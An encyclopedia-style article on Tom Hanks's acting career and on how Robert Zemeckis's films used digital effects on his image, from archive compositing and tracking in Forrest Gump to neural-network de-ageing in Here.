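# Tom Hanks: acting career and early encounters with digital filmmaking

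## How did Tom Hanks become a leading film actor?

Tom Hanks (born 1956) is an American actor, producer and director who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1994 and again in 1995. Three of his films with the director Robert Zemeckis are also part of the history of digital filmmaking. Effects artists put Hanks into old newsreels for *Forrest Gump* (1994), digitally recorded his movements to animate characters in *The Polar Express* (2004), and used computers to make him look younger in *Here* (2024).

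### From Cleveland to *Splash*

Hanks came to acting through college theatre classes in California. He spent two years at Chabot College, where his first part was George in *Our Town*, according to California Community Colleges' *Tom Hanks*, and then moved to the state university in Sacramento. He dropped out when the Great Lakes Shakespeare Festival (later the Great Lakes Theater Festival) in Cleveland, Ohio, offered him an internship. The festival hired him in 1977 and paid him $45 a week, according to CBS News' *Tom Hanks Goes Back To His Roots*. Over three summers there he earned his card from Actors' Equity, the American stage actors' union.

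The company alternated its plays, so the crew had to change the set every night, and Hanks worked on lighting, set design and stage management as well as acting. His first big role was Grumio, a servant in *The Taming of the Shrew*. In 1978 he won a Cleveland critics' award as Proteus, the faithless friend in *The Two Gentlemen of Verona*. In an interview with Smitek for *Life According to Tom Hanks* (2009), he emphasized the discipline most. He said that film actors can get away with turning up late or not knowing their lines, but that he still could not.

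Hanks was out of work in New York for about six months before the Riverside Shakespeare Company cast him "right off the street", according to Wright State University's *checking in* (2018), as the lead in Machiavelli's comedy *The Mandrake*. He made his film debut in a low-budget slasher film, *He Knows You're Alone* (1980). The same year he got one of the two leads in *Bosom Buddies*, an ABC sitcom about young advertising men who dress as women to live in an inexpensive women-only hotel. Hanks told Smitek that he shouted through the first three episodes because he thought he had to be heard at the back of the sound stage. The series lasted two seasons.

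In 1982 he guest-starred on another sitcom, *Happy Days*, as a man in a karate outfit who kicks Fonzie, the show's unbeatable hero, through a window. Two of the programme's writers, Lowell Ganz and Babaloo Mandel, had also written *Splash* (1984), a romantic comedy about a man and a mermaid. Ron Howard, a former star of *Happy Days*, was preparing to direct it for Disney on a small budget. Hanks says in Kolgraf's *Tom Hanks Reveals How His 'Happy Days' Guest Role Led to Starring* (2023) that nobody else would take the job, and someone thought of the man who had kicked Fonzie. He went in thinking he was reading for the main character's wisecracking brother, but Howard then telephoned and asked him to try for the lead.

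Howard gives more of the credit to *Bosom Buddies*. In Cheat Sheet's *How a Softball Game Led Ron Howard to Cast Tom Hanks*, he recalls that an assistant who loved the series kept recommending Hanks, whom Howard had met at a softball game. Howard had not seen the *Happy Days* episode, though its writers also vouched for Hanks. The two versions are compatible, since both shows earned Hanks recommendations, but he still had to win the role at an audition.

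Speaking on stage for BAFTA's *Tom Hanks* (2013), Hanks recalled that at the first read-through he tried to get a laugh on every line, as he had learned to do in television, and got none. Howard took him aside and told him that getting laughs was not his job in this film: "your job is to love that girl."

### Comedies, a first nomination and a bad patch

*Splash* was a surprise hit, taking more than $69 million, and Hanks spent the next few years mostly in comedies such as *Bachelor Party* (1984) and *The Money Pit* (1986). He has joked that many scripts of the period were second-rate imitations of Bill Murray films and that he was happy to do them. He moved away from this kind of comedy in *Nothing in Common* (1986), playing a young man at odds with his father. He said afterwards that the film had changed what he wanted from the work, and he contrasted its story about two people with *The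 Money Pit*, which he described as really about a man and his house.

Hanks got the lead in *Big* (1988) almost by accident. Robert De Niro had been involved for a while, but the financing fell through and the studio changed hands before the project came around again with Penny Marshall directing. Hanks plays Josh, a boy who wakes up in a grown man's body. He spent three or four months preparing by playing with toy soldiers and inventing games of make-believe. In one scene, Josh tries to convince his best friend of who he is. The script had him recite a list of shared memories, which Hanks found lifeless, so he suggested a summer-camp song that only the two boys would know. The part brought him his first Academy Award nomination for Best Actor.

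Hanks made *Punchline* before *Big*, but it was released afterward. He plays a self-loathing stand-up comedian. The writer-director, David Seltzer, admitted that the routines in the script were not funny, so Hanks performed three or four sets a week in clubs. The sets went horribly for weeks. His routines in the film use the material that survived. Critics generally thought he was better than the film, and Sheff, in *Tom Hanks*, dates the first talk of an Oscar to its release.

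Three of his next films did poorly at the box office: *The 'Burbs* (1989), *Joe Versus the Volcano* (1990) and *The Bonfire of the Vanities* (1990). In *Bonfire* he played a greedy Wall Street man involved in a hit-and-run accident. His one commercial success of these years was *Turner & Hooch* (1989), in which he played a detective with a slobbering dog for a partner. In a *Vanity Fair* profile, however, Sessums (1994) listed it with *Bonfire* among the "well-intentioned mistakes".

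Hanks's recovery began with Marshall's *A League of Their Own* (1992), in which he played a washed-up baseball star who manages a women's team. *Sleepless in Seattle* and *Philadelphia* followed in 1993. In a 1994 review for *TIME*, which the magazine reprinted as *Hollywood's Last Decent Man*, the critic Richard Corliss put the three films' combined American takings at $310 million (Corliss, 2014).

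Hanks thought that his acting had changed at this point. He told Sessums that his "modern era of moviemaking" started with *A League of Their Own*, because he had discovered enough about himself by then, and that his work had become "much less presentationally fake". An anecdote from his 2013 interview illustrates this change. In Nora Ephron's script for *Sleepless in Seattle*, a widower cancelled a weekend with a new girlfriend because his small son disliked her. Hanks told Ephron, in cruder words, that no man who had been alone for four years would do that, and she worked the objection into the film. He thought comedy was fine as long as it came from behaviour that an audience would recognise as true.

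This is Hanks's own account, and he gave the first half of it when he had a film to promote. Corliss saw more continuity, tracing the despair Hanks shows in *Philadelphia* back to a quiet scene in *Big* where the overgrown boy sits alone in a frightening hotel room.

### *Philadelphia*

Jonathan Demme's *Philadelphia* was the first major Hollywood film about AIDS, as BFI's *Philadelphia* notes. It appeared twelve years after doctors in the United States first recognised the disease. Hanks plays Andrew Beckett, a gay corporate lawyer whose firm fires him when the partners discover he is ill. Denzel Washington plays the homophobic attorney who takes his case.

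To play a man wasting away in *Philadelphia*, Hanks thinned his hair and lost 30 pounds, or 35 by some accounts. Audiences already knew him from *Turner & Hooch*, and the film relied on his popularity to draw many who would otherwise have avoided its subject. Hanks said in 2013 that it was going to compete with Arnold Schwarzenegger adventures for people who believed that they knew nobody gay and that AIDS had not touched their lives.

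Demme's shooting style was demanding because he had his actors look straight into the lens. In the best-known scene, Beckett explains a Maria Callas aria to his lawyer while the recording plays. The sound mixer wanted to keep speech and music separate, and he and Hanks discussed stopping the record between lines or hiding a small receiver in Hanks's ear. Demme told them to play the music loud and deal with the problem later. So Hanks went through the whole aria in every take, working in a real loft in Philadelphia from about three until five in the morning.

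Critics disagreed about *Philadelphia*. The Los Angeles Times' *Bittersweet 'Philadelphia'* called the film a milestone and both leads affecting, but said Hanks's performance won little besides sympathy, even in the aria scene. Corliss thought a single long look outside Washington's office was enough to justify Hanks's Oscar. Many reviews of the film were poor, and the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer published an article on why he hated it. Hanks, who calls Kramer the hero of the AIDS movement, believes the argument helped bring in the film's intended audience.

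Hanks won the Best Actor Oscar on 21 March 1994. His acceptance speech, in which he paid tribute to a gay teacher from his high school, is among the best remembered in Oscar history (Asmelash, *Revisit the Tom Hanks Oscars Acceptance Speech That Spielberg Called 'Incredible'*).

### *Forrest Gump*

His next film, *Forrest Gump*, was already finished. Its director, Robert Zemeckis, had made *Back to the Future*, *Who Framed Roger Rabbit* and *Death Becomes Her*, which all depended heavily on visual effects. Visual effects are images that filmmakers create or change after filming, or combine with camera footage. Computer-generated imagery (CGI) is made on a computer instead of being photographed. Compositing combines separately made images into one picture, which is how Forrest meets dead presidents in the film.

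Gump is an Alabama man with an IQ of 75 who wanders through American history from the 1950s to the early 1980s. He becomes a football player, a war hero and a millionaire without quite understanding why. Eric Roth adapted the story from Winston Groom's 1986 novel and made it warmer. Hanks had to lead a film of nearly two and a half hours as a man who hardly changes, without turning him into a joke.

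Zemeckis told Hanks at the start that he could not make *Forrest Gump* unless his lead actor was "a complete soulmate" in it. The main cast and Roth spent two weeks in a room, talking through the scenes and changing the script. Hanks and Zemeckis cast the young Forrest before settling on the character's voice, rather than teaching a child actor to imitate whatever Hanks came up with. Hanks then taped his conversations with the boy, Michael Conner Humphreys, and adopted his accent, cadence and odd way of holding his hands.

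Hanks also worked on making Gump's behavior logical. In the draft, Gump and his friend Bubba were clumsy recruits who wrecked jeeps. Hanks objected that the army would have thrown them out, and that a man who does exactly what he is told should make an excellent soldier. Zemeckis then had Gump set a record for reassembling his weapon. Hanks's rule was that Gump could never move faster than his own common sense. When common sense wasn't enough, Gump would rely on God, his mother's advice or what he had learned from Jenny, the girl he loves.

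Reviewers disagreed about *Forrest Gump* far more than about Hanks. The headline of The Seattle Times' *'Forrest Gump'* (1994) called him the reason the film works, though the review conceded that not all of it does. In the Los Angeles Times' *Simple Lessons From 'Gump'*, Kenneth Turan preferred the effects to the sentiment and never quite forgot that he was watching a performance, but he thought the film would be in serious trouble without Hanks. Corliss found it closer to a mini-series than a movie and credited Hanks with holding it together. Janet Maslin's review in *The New York Times*, collected on IMDb, likened the film to a coffee-table book about special effects. The Spokesman-Review reported that people also argued over the film's politics, with some seeing it as a celebration of liberal values and others of conservative ones.

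*Forrest Gump* cost $55 million, opened in the United States on 6 July 1994 and eventually grossed about $678 million worldwide. By the following March it had earned more than $317 million, and the Associated Press' *'Forrest Gump' Handed Ultimate Box of Chocolates* ranked it as the fourth-biggest earner in Hollywood's history. Hanks had agreed to take a share of the gross receipts instead of a salary and reportedly made around $40 million.

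*Forrest Gump* received 13 Academy Award nominations and won six awards on 27 March 1995. *The 67th Academy Awards*, from the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, lists its wins as Best Picture, Directing, Actor in a Leading Role, Adapted Screenplay, Film Editing and Visual Effects. For Best Actor, Hanks beat Morgan Freeman, Nigel Hawthorne, Paul Newman and John Travolta, who had turned down the part of Gump.

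Before Hanks, only Spencer Tracy had won Best Actor in consecutive years, for *Captains Courageous* (1937) and *Boys Town* (1938). According to Filmsite's *1994 Academy Awards*, Hanks was the fifth performer to win consecutive Oscars in any acting category. One of the earlier four was Jason Robards, who won for supporting roles and plays the head of Beckett's law firm in *Philadelphia*.

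## What has Hanks done since his second Academy Award?

Ron Howard's *Apollo 13* (1995) opened three months after Hanks won his second Oscar. Hanks plays Jim Lovell, who commanded the 1970 Moon mission that had to turn back when an oxygen tank exploded. Howard filmed weightless scenes aboard a NASA training aircraft that flies in steep arcs, which makes everyone inside float for about 25 seconds at a time. The film received nine Oscar nominations, none for Hanks, and won for editing and sound.

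### History and war

Hanks had built model rockets as a boy and watched the space flights of the 1960s live on television. After *Apollo 13* he became executive producer of *From the Earth to the Moon* (1998), a 12-part HBO drama about the American space programme. He also worked on the scripts of four episodes and directed one. The series cost $68 million, a huge sum for television at the time.

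In Steven Spielberg's *Saving Private Ryan* (1998), Hanks plays Captain Miller, who survives the D-Day landings and then leads a small squad across Normandy to find one soldier and send him home. Miller was a schoolteacher before the war, but he keeps this from his men, who run a betting pool on what his job was. Spielberg won his second directing Oscar for the film. He directed Hanks again as an FBI agent in *Catch Me If You Can* (2002), a traveller stranded at an airport in *The Terminal* (2004), a lawyer in *Bridge of Spies* (2015) and a newspaper editor in *The Post* (2017).

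The two men also produced three Second World War dramas for television: *Band of Brothers* (2001), *The Pacific* (2010) and *Masters of the Air* (2024). *Band of Brothers* follows a company of American paratroopers from training to the end of the war. Hanks co-wrote one episode and directed another. Just before filming the episode he directed, he dropped a young actor, Connor Ratliff, reportedly because he thought Ratliff had "dead eyes". Ratliff later made a podcast called *Dead Eyes* about losing the part, and Hanks discussed it with him for 90 minutes as a guest in 2022.

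Hanks wrote the screenplay of *Greyhound* (2020) and stars as Ernest Krause, a naval officer who has to protect a convoy from German submarines in the Atlantic. Sony had planned to open the film in cinemas that June but sold it to Apple's streaming service because of the pandemic. A sequel is in post-production. In May 2026 the History Channel launched *World War II with Tom Hanks*, a documentary series that he narrates and executive-produced.

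### *Cast Away*

Hanks leads a group in most of these films, but in Robert Zemeckis's *Cast Away* (2000) he is alone for much of the running time. He plays Chuck Noland, a FedEx systems analyst obsessed with punctuality, who survives a plane crash and spends four years on an uninhabited island.

Zemeckis stopped filming for about a year so that Hanks could lose weight and grow out his hair and beard, and made another film in the meantime. He also left music out of the island scenes. Because these scenes also have very little speech, Hanks had to show what Noland feels through his actions, such as how he tries to open a coconut or how he reacts when he finally gets a fire going.

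The script gives Noland one partner, a volleyball with a face on it that he calls Wilson. The ball gives him a reason to speak aloud while he is alone. It is also a risk, because the audience has to accept that he grieves when it floats away. Hanks plays the loss seriously, having learned years earlier on *Splash* to stop trying to get laughs.

Roger Ebert of the *Chicago Sun-Times* admired how Hanks, alone on screen for much of *Cast Away* (2000), won sympathy "with his eyes and his body language" and never strained for an effect. Hanks received a Golden Globe and his fifth Oscar nomination for Best Actor for the role. He is again almost the only human on screen in *Finch* (2021), though he has a dog and a robot for company.

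### The everyman and the exceptions

Critics often compare Hanks to James Stewart, and Ebert developed the comparison most fully. He thought audiences see most film stars as fantasies but recognise themselves in a few, among them Stewart, Spencer Tracy and Henry Fonda. In Ebert's view, Hanks persuades people that he thinks much as they do and would act as they would, only more nobly. Ebert added that Hanks must be either a fundamentally good person or "an even better actor than we think."

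Two of the real people Hanks has played since 2013 are good at their jobs and uncomfortable with being called heroes. In Paul Greengrass's *Captain Phillips* (2013), he plays the captain of a cargo ship that Somali pirates hijack. Phillips stays methodical for most of the film, but after his rescue he can hardly answer a medic's simplest questions. Greengrass cast a real navy medic and let the two improvise the scene. Hanks received BAFTA and Golden Globe nominations for the role, but not an Oscar nomination. In Clint Eastwood's *Sully* (2016), he plays Chesley Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River and then had to defend the decision to investigators.

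Hanks played Fred Rogers, the gentle children's television host, in *A Beautiful Day in the Neighborhood* (2019). The role was harder because Rogers could easily have seemed too good to be true. The director, Marielle Heller, introduces him to the audience through the main character, a journalist who doubts him. Hanks was nominated for Best Supporting Actor, his first Oscar nomination since *Cast Away* 19 years earlier. Of his six nominations to date, the other five were for Best Actor: *Big*, *Philadelphia*, *Forrest Gump*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Cast Away*. He won for *Philadelphia* and *Forrest Gump*.

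Some of his parts don't fit Ebert's description. In Sam Mendes's *Road to Perdition* (2002) he plays Michael Sullivan, a killer for an Irish-American gang in the 1930s. The role is less of a departure than it sounds, since Sullivan spends most of the film on the run trying to protect his son, and an audience can side with him as a father. In the Coen brothers' *The Ladykillers* (2004) he plays a crook who speaks in flowery language and plots to murder his landlady.

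In Baz Luhrmann's *Elvis* (2022), Hanks plays Colonel Tom Parker, the manager who exploited Elvis Presley, under heavy make-up and with a thick accent. The film was well liked, but the Golden Raspberry Awards, a joke prize for the worst work of the year, named Hanks Worst Supporting Actor. It is hard to tell from this whether he cannot play a man without decency or whether people don't want to watch him do it. Either way, the everyman label describes his most successful roles better than it describes his range.

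In his most profitable live-action series, Hanks plays Robert Langdon, a Harvard professor who deciphers symbols while running from his enemies. Ron Howard directed all three films, *The Da Vinci Code* (2006), *Angels & Demons* (2009) and *Inferno* (2016). The first grossed more than $750 million despite mostly poor reviews, and Hanks's fee for the second was reportedly the highest any actor had ever received. Each sequel earned less than the film before it.

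### Woody

Hanks's longest-running role is the voice of Woody, a 1950s-style cowboy doll with a pull-string. He has played Woody since *Toy Story* (1995), the first feature film made entirely with computer animation. To persuade him to take the role, the director, John Lasseter, had his team at Pixar animate Woody to some of Hanks's dialogue from *Turner & Hooch*.

For the finished film, too, Hanks first recorded his lines in a studio, and the animators then built the performance around the recording. They used keyframe animation, in which an artist sets the main poses and the computer fills in the movement between them. Woody was a kind of digital puppet with 723 controls, including 212 for the face and 58 for the mouth.

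To make Woody look up in surprise, for example, an animator listens to the line, sets the controls for a frowning face on one frame, and sets them again for raised eyebrows half a second later. Film runs at 24 frames a second, so the computer works out the 11 frames between those two poses. The animator then checks the result and adds or moves poses wherever the motion looks mechanical. Matching the characters' mouths and expressions to the actors' voices took about a week for every eight seconds of film.

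Hanks and the animators created Woody's performance together. Hanks supplied the voice, with its timing, pitch and rising panic, and the animators decided how Woody's face and body would move. They did not record Hanks's movements to animate Woody, unlike Zemeckis's crew, who later did so for the characters of *The Polar Express* (2004). Hanks's brother Jim voices Woody in other media, such as video games.

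Hanks returned for *Toy Story* sequels in 1999, 2010 and 2019, and said before the release of *Toy Story 4* that it would be the last. *Toy Story 5* opened in the United States on 19 June 2026. Woody, who has left the other toys, comes back to help the cowgirl Jessie when a tablet computer takes over their owner's attention. Disney estimated the worldwide opening at $312 million in a press release, *'Toy Story 5' Soars to Biggest Global Opening of 2026* (WebWire, 2026), but the final count was $310.2 million.

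*Toy Story 5* had taken $1.07 billion by early August, more than any other film in the series before adjusting for inflation, according to Fuster (2026), in *'Toy Story 5' Brings Disney Franchise's Value to $16 Billion*. By mid-November it had taken $1.15 billion, on a budget of $250 million. The $16 billion in the headline is Disney's estimate of the whole franchise's income value, from a study the company commissioned.

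Of the 332 reviews of *Toy Story 5* on Rotten Tomatoes, 92% were favourable, but Peter Bradshaw of *The Guardian* gave it two stars out of five. Clint Gage of IGN liked the film but thought it didn't need Woody. The story centres on Jessie, so the film's takings are weak evidence of Hanks's box-office appeal.

### Directing and Playtone

Hanks wrote and directed his first feature, *That Thing You Do!* (1996), about a 1960s pop group with a single hit. He also played a representative of their record company, Play-Tone. He and the producer Gary Goetzman then named their own company Playtone after it, and have used it to make films, television drama and documentaries.

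Playtone's most surprising success was *My Big Fat Greek Wedding* (2002), a romantic comedy with no stars that cost about $5 million and grossed more than $360 million. In 2007 Hanks and his fellow producers sued Gold Circle Films, another company behind the film, over their share of the profits. Playtone's television dramas include *John Adams* (2008), about the second American president, and *Olive Kitteridge* (2014), about a retired schoolteacher in Maine. Hanks has won seven Emmy Awards for programmes he produced, but none for acting.

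Hanks has been less successful as a director. He directed and co-wrote *Larry Crowne* (2011), in which he plays a man who loses his job at a large store because he never went to university, and enrols at a community college, as Hanks once did. Julia Roberts plays his teacher. Only 35% of 175 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, and Hanks has not directed a feature film since. Larry is as decent and ordinary as any character Hanks has played, which suggests that his everyman manner is not enough to make a film work without a strong story.

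Other disappointments include *The Circle* (2017), in which Hanks plays the head of a sinister technology company, and Zemeckis's remake of *Pinocchio* (2022), in which he plays Geppetto. Both got poor reviews. He has also taken smaller parts, including in Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City* (2023) and *The Phoenician Scheme* (2025). His last leading role on screen before 2026 was in Zemeckis's *Here* (2024).

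### *The Comebacker* and other films to come

Hanks's next film with a release date, *The Comebacker*, returns him to baseball 35 years after *A League of Their Own*. Heller is writing and directing it from a short story by Dave Eggers, whose novels were also adapted into *The Circle* and *A Hologram for the King* (2016). TheWrap's *Tom Hanks' 'The Comebacker' Ignites Bidding War* reported that Sony beat two other studios to the film. Playtone is producing it with Heller's company.

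In *The Comebacker*, a young New York Mets pitcher, played by Callum Turner, is hit on the head by a ball and starts to behave oddly, at times speaking like a poet. Hanks plays his pitching coach and Patricia Clarkson plays the coach's wife, according to Dark Horizons' *Amy Madigan Set For "The Comebacker"*. The producers expected to start shooting in October 2026, according to rova's *tom hanks reuniting with marielle heller for baseball movie the comebacker*, and filming was under way late that year. Sony has set the release for 30 July 2027, TheWrap's *Tom Hanks Baseball Comedy 'The Comebacker' Sets July 2027 Release at Sony* reported.

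Hanks has also finished shooting *Lincoln in the Bardo*, in which he plays Abraham Lincoln. The film mixes live action with stop-motion animation, which makes models appear to move by photographing them one small movement at a time. Neither this film nor the *Greyhound* sequel has a firm release date.

### Back to the stage

Hanks began in the theatre but did not appear on Broadway until he was 56. In *Lucky Guy* (2013) he played Mike McAlary, a New York tabloid columnist. Nora Ephron, who had directed him in *Sleepless in Seattle* and *You've Got Mail* (1998), wrote the play and died the year before it opened. It ran for 104 performances after its previews, and Hanks earned a Tony nomination. In 2018 he returned to Shakespeare, playing Falstaff in a Los Angeles production of *Henry IV*.

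Hanks and James Glossman wrote his next play, *This World of Tomorrow*, based on several of Hanks's short stories. He had been publishing stories since 2014, when *The New Yorker* printed one about four friends who fly to the Moon. Kenny Leon directed the play at The Shed, an arts centre in New York, from 30 October to 21 December 2025. Hanks played Bert Allenberry, a technology entrepreneur from 2089 who visits the 1939 World's Fair in New York. Bert falls for a woman there, played by Kelli O'Hara, and keeps travelling back to the same day to see her.

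The eight-week run sold out, which reflects the demand to see Hanks in person more than the quality of the script. Mandell found the script quaint and unremarkable in *This World of Tomorrow Review. Tom Hanks writes a play* (2025). Hanks and O'Hara will take the play to Broadway in the autumn of 2027, with Leon directing again, as McEntee reported in *Tom Hanks and Kelli O'Hara to Star in 'This World of Tomorrow'* (2026). It will be Hanks's first Broadway appearance in 14 years. The production is going to one of the Shubert company's theatres, but the producers had not announced which one when Bubbeo wrote *Tom Hanks, Kelli O'Hara to star in 'This World of Tomorrow'* (2026) in late October.

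## How did computers alter film of Hanks in Forrest Gump and Here?

Hanks acted his own part in both films, and Robert Zemeckis used computers to alter the footage. In *Forrest Gump* (1994), effects artists placed Hanks in old film of politicians and celebrities and changed what some of those people appeared to say. In *Here* (2024), they altered Hanks himself by giving him a younger face.

### The meeting with Kennedy

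Industrial Light & Magic (ILM), the company George Lucas founded to make the effects for *Star Wars*, also made the effects for *Forrest Gump*, with Ken Ralston as supervisor. In one scene Forrest visits the White House with a team of college football stars and shakes President Kennedy's hand.

ILM's artists first had to find film of Kennedy shaking somebody's hand in the Oval Office. According to No Film School, they chose a clip of him greeting a woman. Kennedy's arm and gaze were already right, so the artists only needed to replace the woman.

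Hanks then performed his half of the handshake against a blue screen, a plain background that a computer can remove because little of the actor is the same blue. Looper's *What Forrest Gump Looks Like Without Special Effects* describes how he lined up his hand and eyes with reference points that stood in for Kennedy's. He had to match the timing of a movement Kennedy had made some thirty years earlier, so he did several takes and the artists chose the closest match.

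Next they separated Kennedy from the woman and his surroundings by rotoscoping, which means tracing a figure's outline frame by frame. The crew had also built a copy of the Oval Office and filmed it as a new background, so the compositors could now combine separate images of the room, Kennedy and Hanks.

A clean new image of Hanks would have stood out against the president, so the artists matched its colour and sharpness to the old footage. They also added the old film's flaws to his image, including grain, the random speckle in photographic film. Grain is much coarser on the 16mm stock that news crews used than on the film of a Hollywood feature.

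### Following a shaky camera

News crews also carried their cameras by hand, moved around, and zoomed in and out. Hanks would have seemed to float if his image hadn't jittered along with Kennedy's. The artists had to measure the movement in every frame and apply it to Hanks, a job called tracking.

J. P. Lewis, a programmer who had recently joined ILM, worked on this problem. He recalled in befores & afters' *How a tracking algorithm helped insert Tom Hanks into news scenes* (2024) that the company's software could already track, but took many hours to follow one point through a single shot. ILM had few of the expensive computers that could do it.

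To track a shot, an artist picks a small patch of one frame, such as the corner of a piece of furniture. The computer tries that patch at every position within a search area in the next frame and scores each position for how well it matches. The obvious score is the difference in brightness, pixel by pixel, but this fails if the picture gets brighter or gains contrast between frames. ILM used a measure called normalised cross-correlation, which Lewis, in *Fast Normalized Cross-Correlation*, sets out in full. In simplified notation it is:

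γ = Σ(f − f̄)(t − t̄) ÷ √[Σ(f − f̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²]

t is the brightness of each pixel in the chosen patch, f is the brightness of the corresponding pixel in the new frame, and t̄ and f̄ are their averages. Σ means the sum over all the pixels. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

Suppose the patch has only three pixels, with brightness 10, 20 and 30, and the same spot in the next frame has brightness 60, 80 and 100. Subtracting the averages, 20 and 80, leaves −10, 0, 10 and −20, 0, 20. The top of the formula is 200 + 0 + 200 = 400, and the bottom is √(200 × 800) = 400, so the score is 1. Both patches get steadily brighter from left to right, and their differences in average brightness and contrast don't affect the score.

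A plain comparison would square the differences of 50, 60 and 70 and add them, giving an error of 11,000. A wrong patch with values of 20, 25 and 20 would count as a better match because its error is only 225, but its correlation score is 0.

ILM already had this formula, and Lewis found a fast way to compute it. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels fits into a search area of 110 by 110 pixels in 5,041 positions. Computing just the top of the formula for all of them takes about 8 million multiplications per frame. Mathematicians had long known a shortcut for the top, the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of waves so that all the positions can be compared at once. The shortcut did not work for the bottom, which needs the average and spread of the brightness under the patch at every position.

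Lewis solved this with a table of running totals, an idea already in use in computer graphics. Each entry holds the sum of the pixel values above it and to its left. To find the total for any rectangle, the computer takes the entry at the bottom-right corner, subtracts the totals for the areas above and to the left, and adds back the part subtracted twice. This takes four entries, however large the rectangle is. A second table does the same for the squares of the pixel values, and the two tables provide the sums used in the formula.

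Lewis later timed both methods on two sequences from the film. The faster method took 1.7 hours instead of 15 on the first sequence, which had 896 frames, and 57 minutes instead of 14.3 hours on the second, which had 490.

Blur and grain in the old footage also made tracking harder, because they left little detail in a small patch. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels would be enough in an ideal digital image, but one that Lewis shows from *Forrest Gump* is more than 40 pixels across. He also added a limited ability to follow rotation and changes of scale, since a correlation score alone fails when the picture tilts or zooms. Where the camera had moved while its shutter was open, the artists had to blur Hanks to match.

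Lewis told befores & afters that his paper on the method and a longer report had about 3,000 citations from other researchers, including some in medical imaging and astronomy.

### New words for old film

In the archive clip, Kennedy was not talking to a football player, so the filmmakers wrote new lines for him and had a voice actor record them. They also filmed the voice actors. The artists then reshaped the historical figures' mouths to fit the words with warping, which stretches part of an image, and morphing, which blends one shape into another.

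The film's weakest effect is making people in archive footage speak new lines, and it is most noticeable when Forrest appears on a talk show beside John Lennon. The host, Dick Cavett, played himself in make-up that made him look twenty years younger, but the footage of Lennon came from a real 1971 interview on Cavett's programme, and the artists had to hide Yoko Ono, who was sitting next to him. Ralston admitted that Lennon's mouth moved in a very particular way and that the result looks odd when you look closely. Kennedy's dialogue works better, which No Film School suggests is because the camera is further away.

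In *Forrest Gump*, the computer altered the performances of the historical figures, most of whom were dead by the time the film opened. Hanks's performance did not need altering in this way because he spoke Forrest's lines himself.

Forrest often takes the place of a real person. The National Archives' *Forrest Gump at the Archives* (2014) identifies several of these people. The original Johnson footage shows the president awarding the Medal of Honor to five men in November 1968. Forrest replaces the third, Sergeant Sammy Lee Davis, who had saved three fellow soldiers in Vietnam. In the scene with Nixon, he replaces Pelton Stewart, whom the Boys Club of America named Boy of the Year in 1971.

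The Johnson scene needed extra work because the president reaches around Davis's neck. The artists replaced Davis with Hanks and then laid Johnson's arms back over him. Johnson never looked at a soldier's wounded buttocks, so for that joke the crew filmed an actor on a new set and put Johnson's head on the actor's body, according to Looper.

Other effects altered Hanks's surroundings. For the table tennis matches, he and his opponent mimed their strokes to a metronome. ILM's animators added the ball afterwards, using a single photograph of a real one, as two crew members recalled in befores & afters' *‘I want to see it!’* (2019). For the scene in which a truck full of bullies chases Forrest, the crew filmed Hanks and the truck separately on the road, and the artists combined the two shots so that he was never in danger.

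### Permission and objections

The Johnson footage came from an Army collection and the Nixon footage from a Navy one. Film that American government employees shoot as part of their work generally carries no copyright in the United States. But the right to use footage is different from the right to use a person's likeness, meaning their recognisable face, voice or body.

Some filmgoers asked in 1994 why it was acceptable to digitally alter footage of dead presidents when a Coca-Cola commercial that revived Humphrey Bogart had seemed in bad taste. George Murphy, ILM's supervisor of computer graphics, defended the work as "gentle and innocent" because it did not change anyone's political views. Mental Floss' *Why the Movie ‘Contact’ Annoyed Bill Clinton* recounts that he also acknowledged that the same techniques could do "extreme things" and that people could no longer take any image for granted.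 His defence depends on viewers knowing that the scenes are a joke, which is safe to assume of people watching the whole comedy but not of those who see only a clip.

Lawyers soon took up the general problem. In *Rebirth and Rejuvenation in a Digital Hollywood*, Martin (1996) called California's right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their likeness, outdated now that computers could simulate celebrities. It remained unclear whether a feature film counts as a commercial use, like an advertisement, or as speech that the US Constitution protects.

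The White House raised the question over Zemeckis's *Contact* (1997), which altered film of President Clinton discussing a rock from Mars so that the president appeared to be discussing a message from aliens. Warner Bros. had sent the White House the scripts and a print of the film but conceded that it had no formal approval. Clinton's press secretary objected to any use of the president's image that made viewers think he had said something he had not. The White House did not ask for cuts, and the scene stayed in.

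*Forrest Gump* invented lines for Kennedy, while *Contact* left Clinton's words almost intact. *Contact* nevertheless drew the formal complaint, probably because Clinton was alive, in office and speaking in what looked like a real news conference.

### A younger Hanks

Films usually show a character's youth by casting a younger actor. In *A Man Called Otto* (2022), Hanks plays a bad-tempered widower, and his son Truman plays the same man in flashbacks. A son can look like his father without any change to his face. But the older actor gives up part of the role, and the audience has to connect two performances.

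Zemeckis wanted Hanks and Robin Wright to play a couple from their teens to old age in *Here*. The film adapts Richard McGuire's graphic novel and shows one living room from a fixed position across generations. Hanks appears at five different ages and Wright at four. Paul Bettany and Kelly Reilly, who play the parents of Hanks's character, each appear at two.

This required extensive de-ageing, which means altering the image to make an actor look younger. The four actors had 53 minutes of full face replacement between them, in shots of up to four minutes. The older method was to build a three-dimensional computer model of each face and animate it. According to befores & afters' *‘Here’* (2024), Kevin Baillie, the visual effects supervisor, ruled this out as too slow and expensive. He also feared the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a face that is almost but not quite human.

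In November 2022, the production filmed Hanks in a scene from the script on a mock-up of the set and paid several companies to make him look 25. The production chose Metaphysic, which was known for a fake video of Tom Cruise. Baillie thought Metaphysic's version looked like Hanks in *Big*, and the test helped get *Here* approved.

Metaphysic used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Its staff collected Hanks's earlier films, interviews, family photographs and press pictures, and extracted images of his face in as many expressions, positions and kinds of light as they could find. The networks learned from these images how his face looked at a given age, such as 18, 30 or 45. Hanks's long career helped, since few people have been filmed so much at every age.

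On the set of *Here*, Hanks acted each scene as he normally would. The software found his face in the frame, and the network produced a younger face with the same expression, angle and lighting. A mask marked the part of the frame to replace, and compositing tools then matched the new face to the shot's colour and detail. In an interview quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *A sense of place*, Zemeckis said, "We can process it and put it on like makeup."

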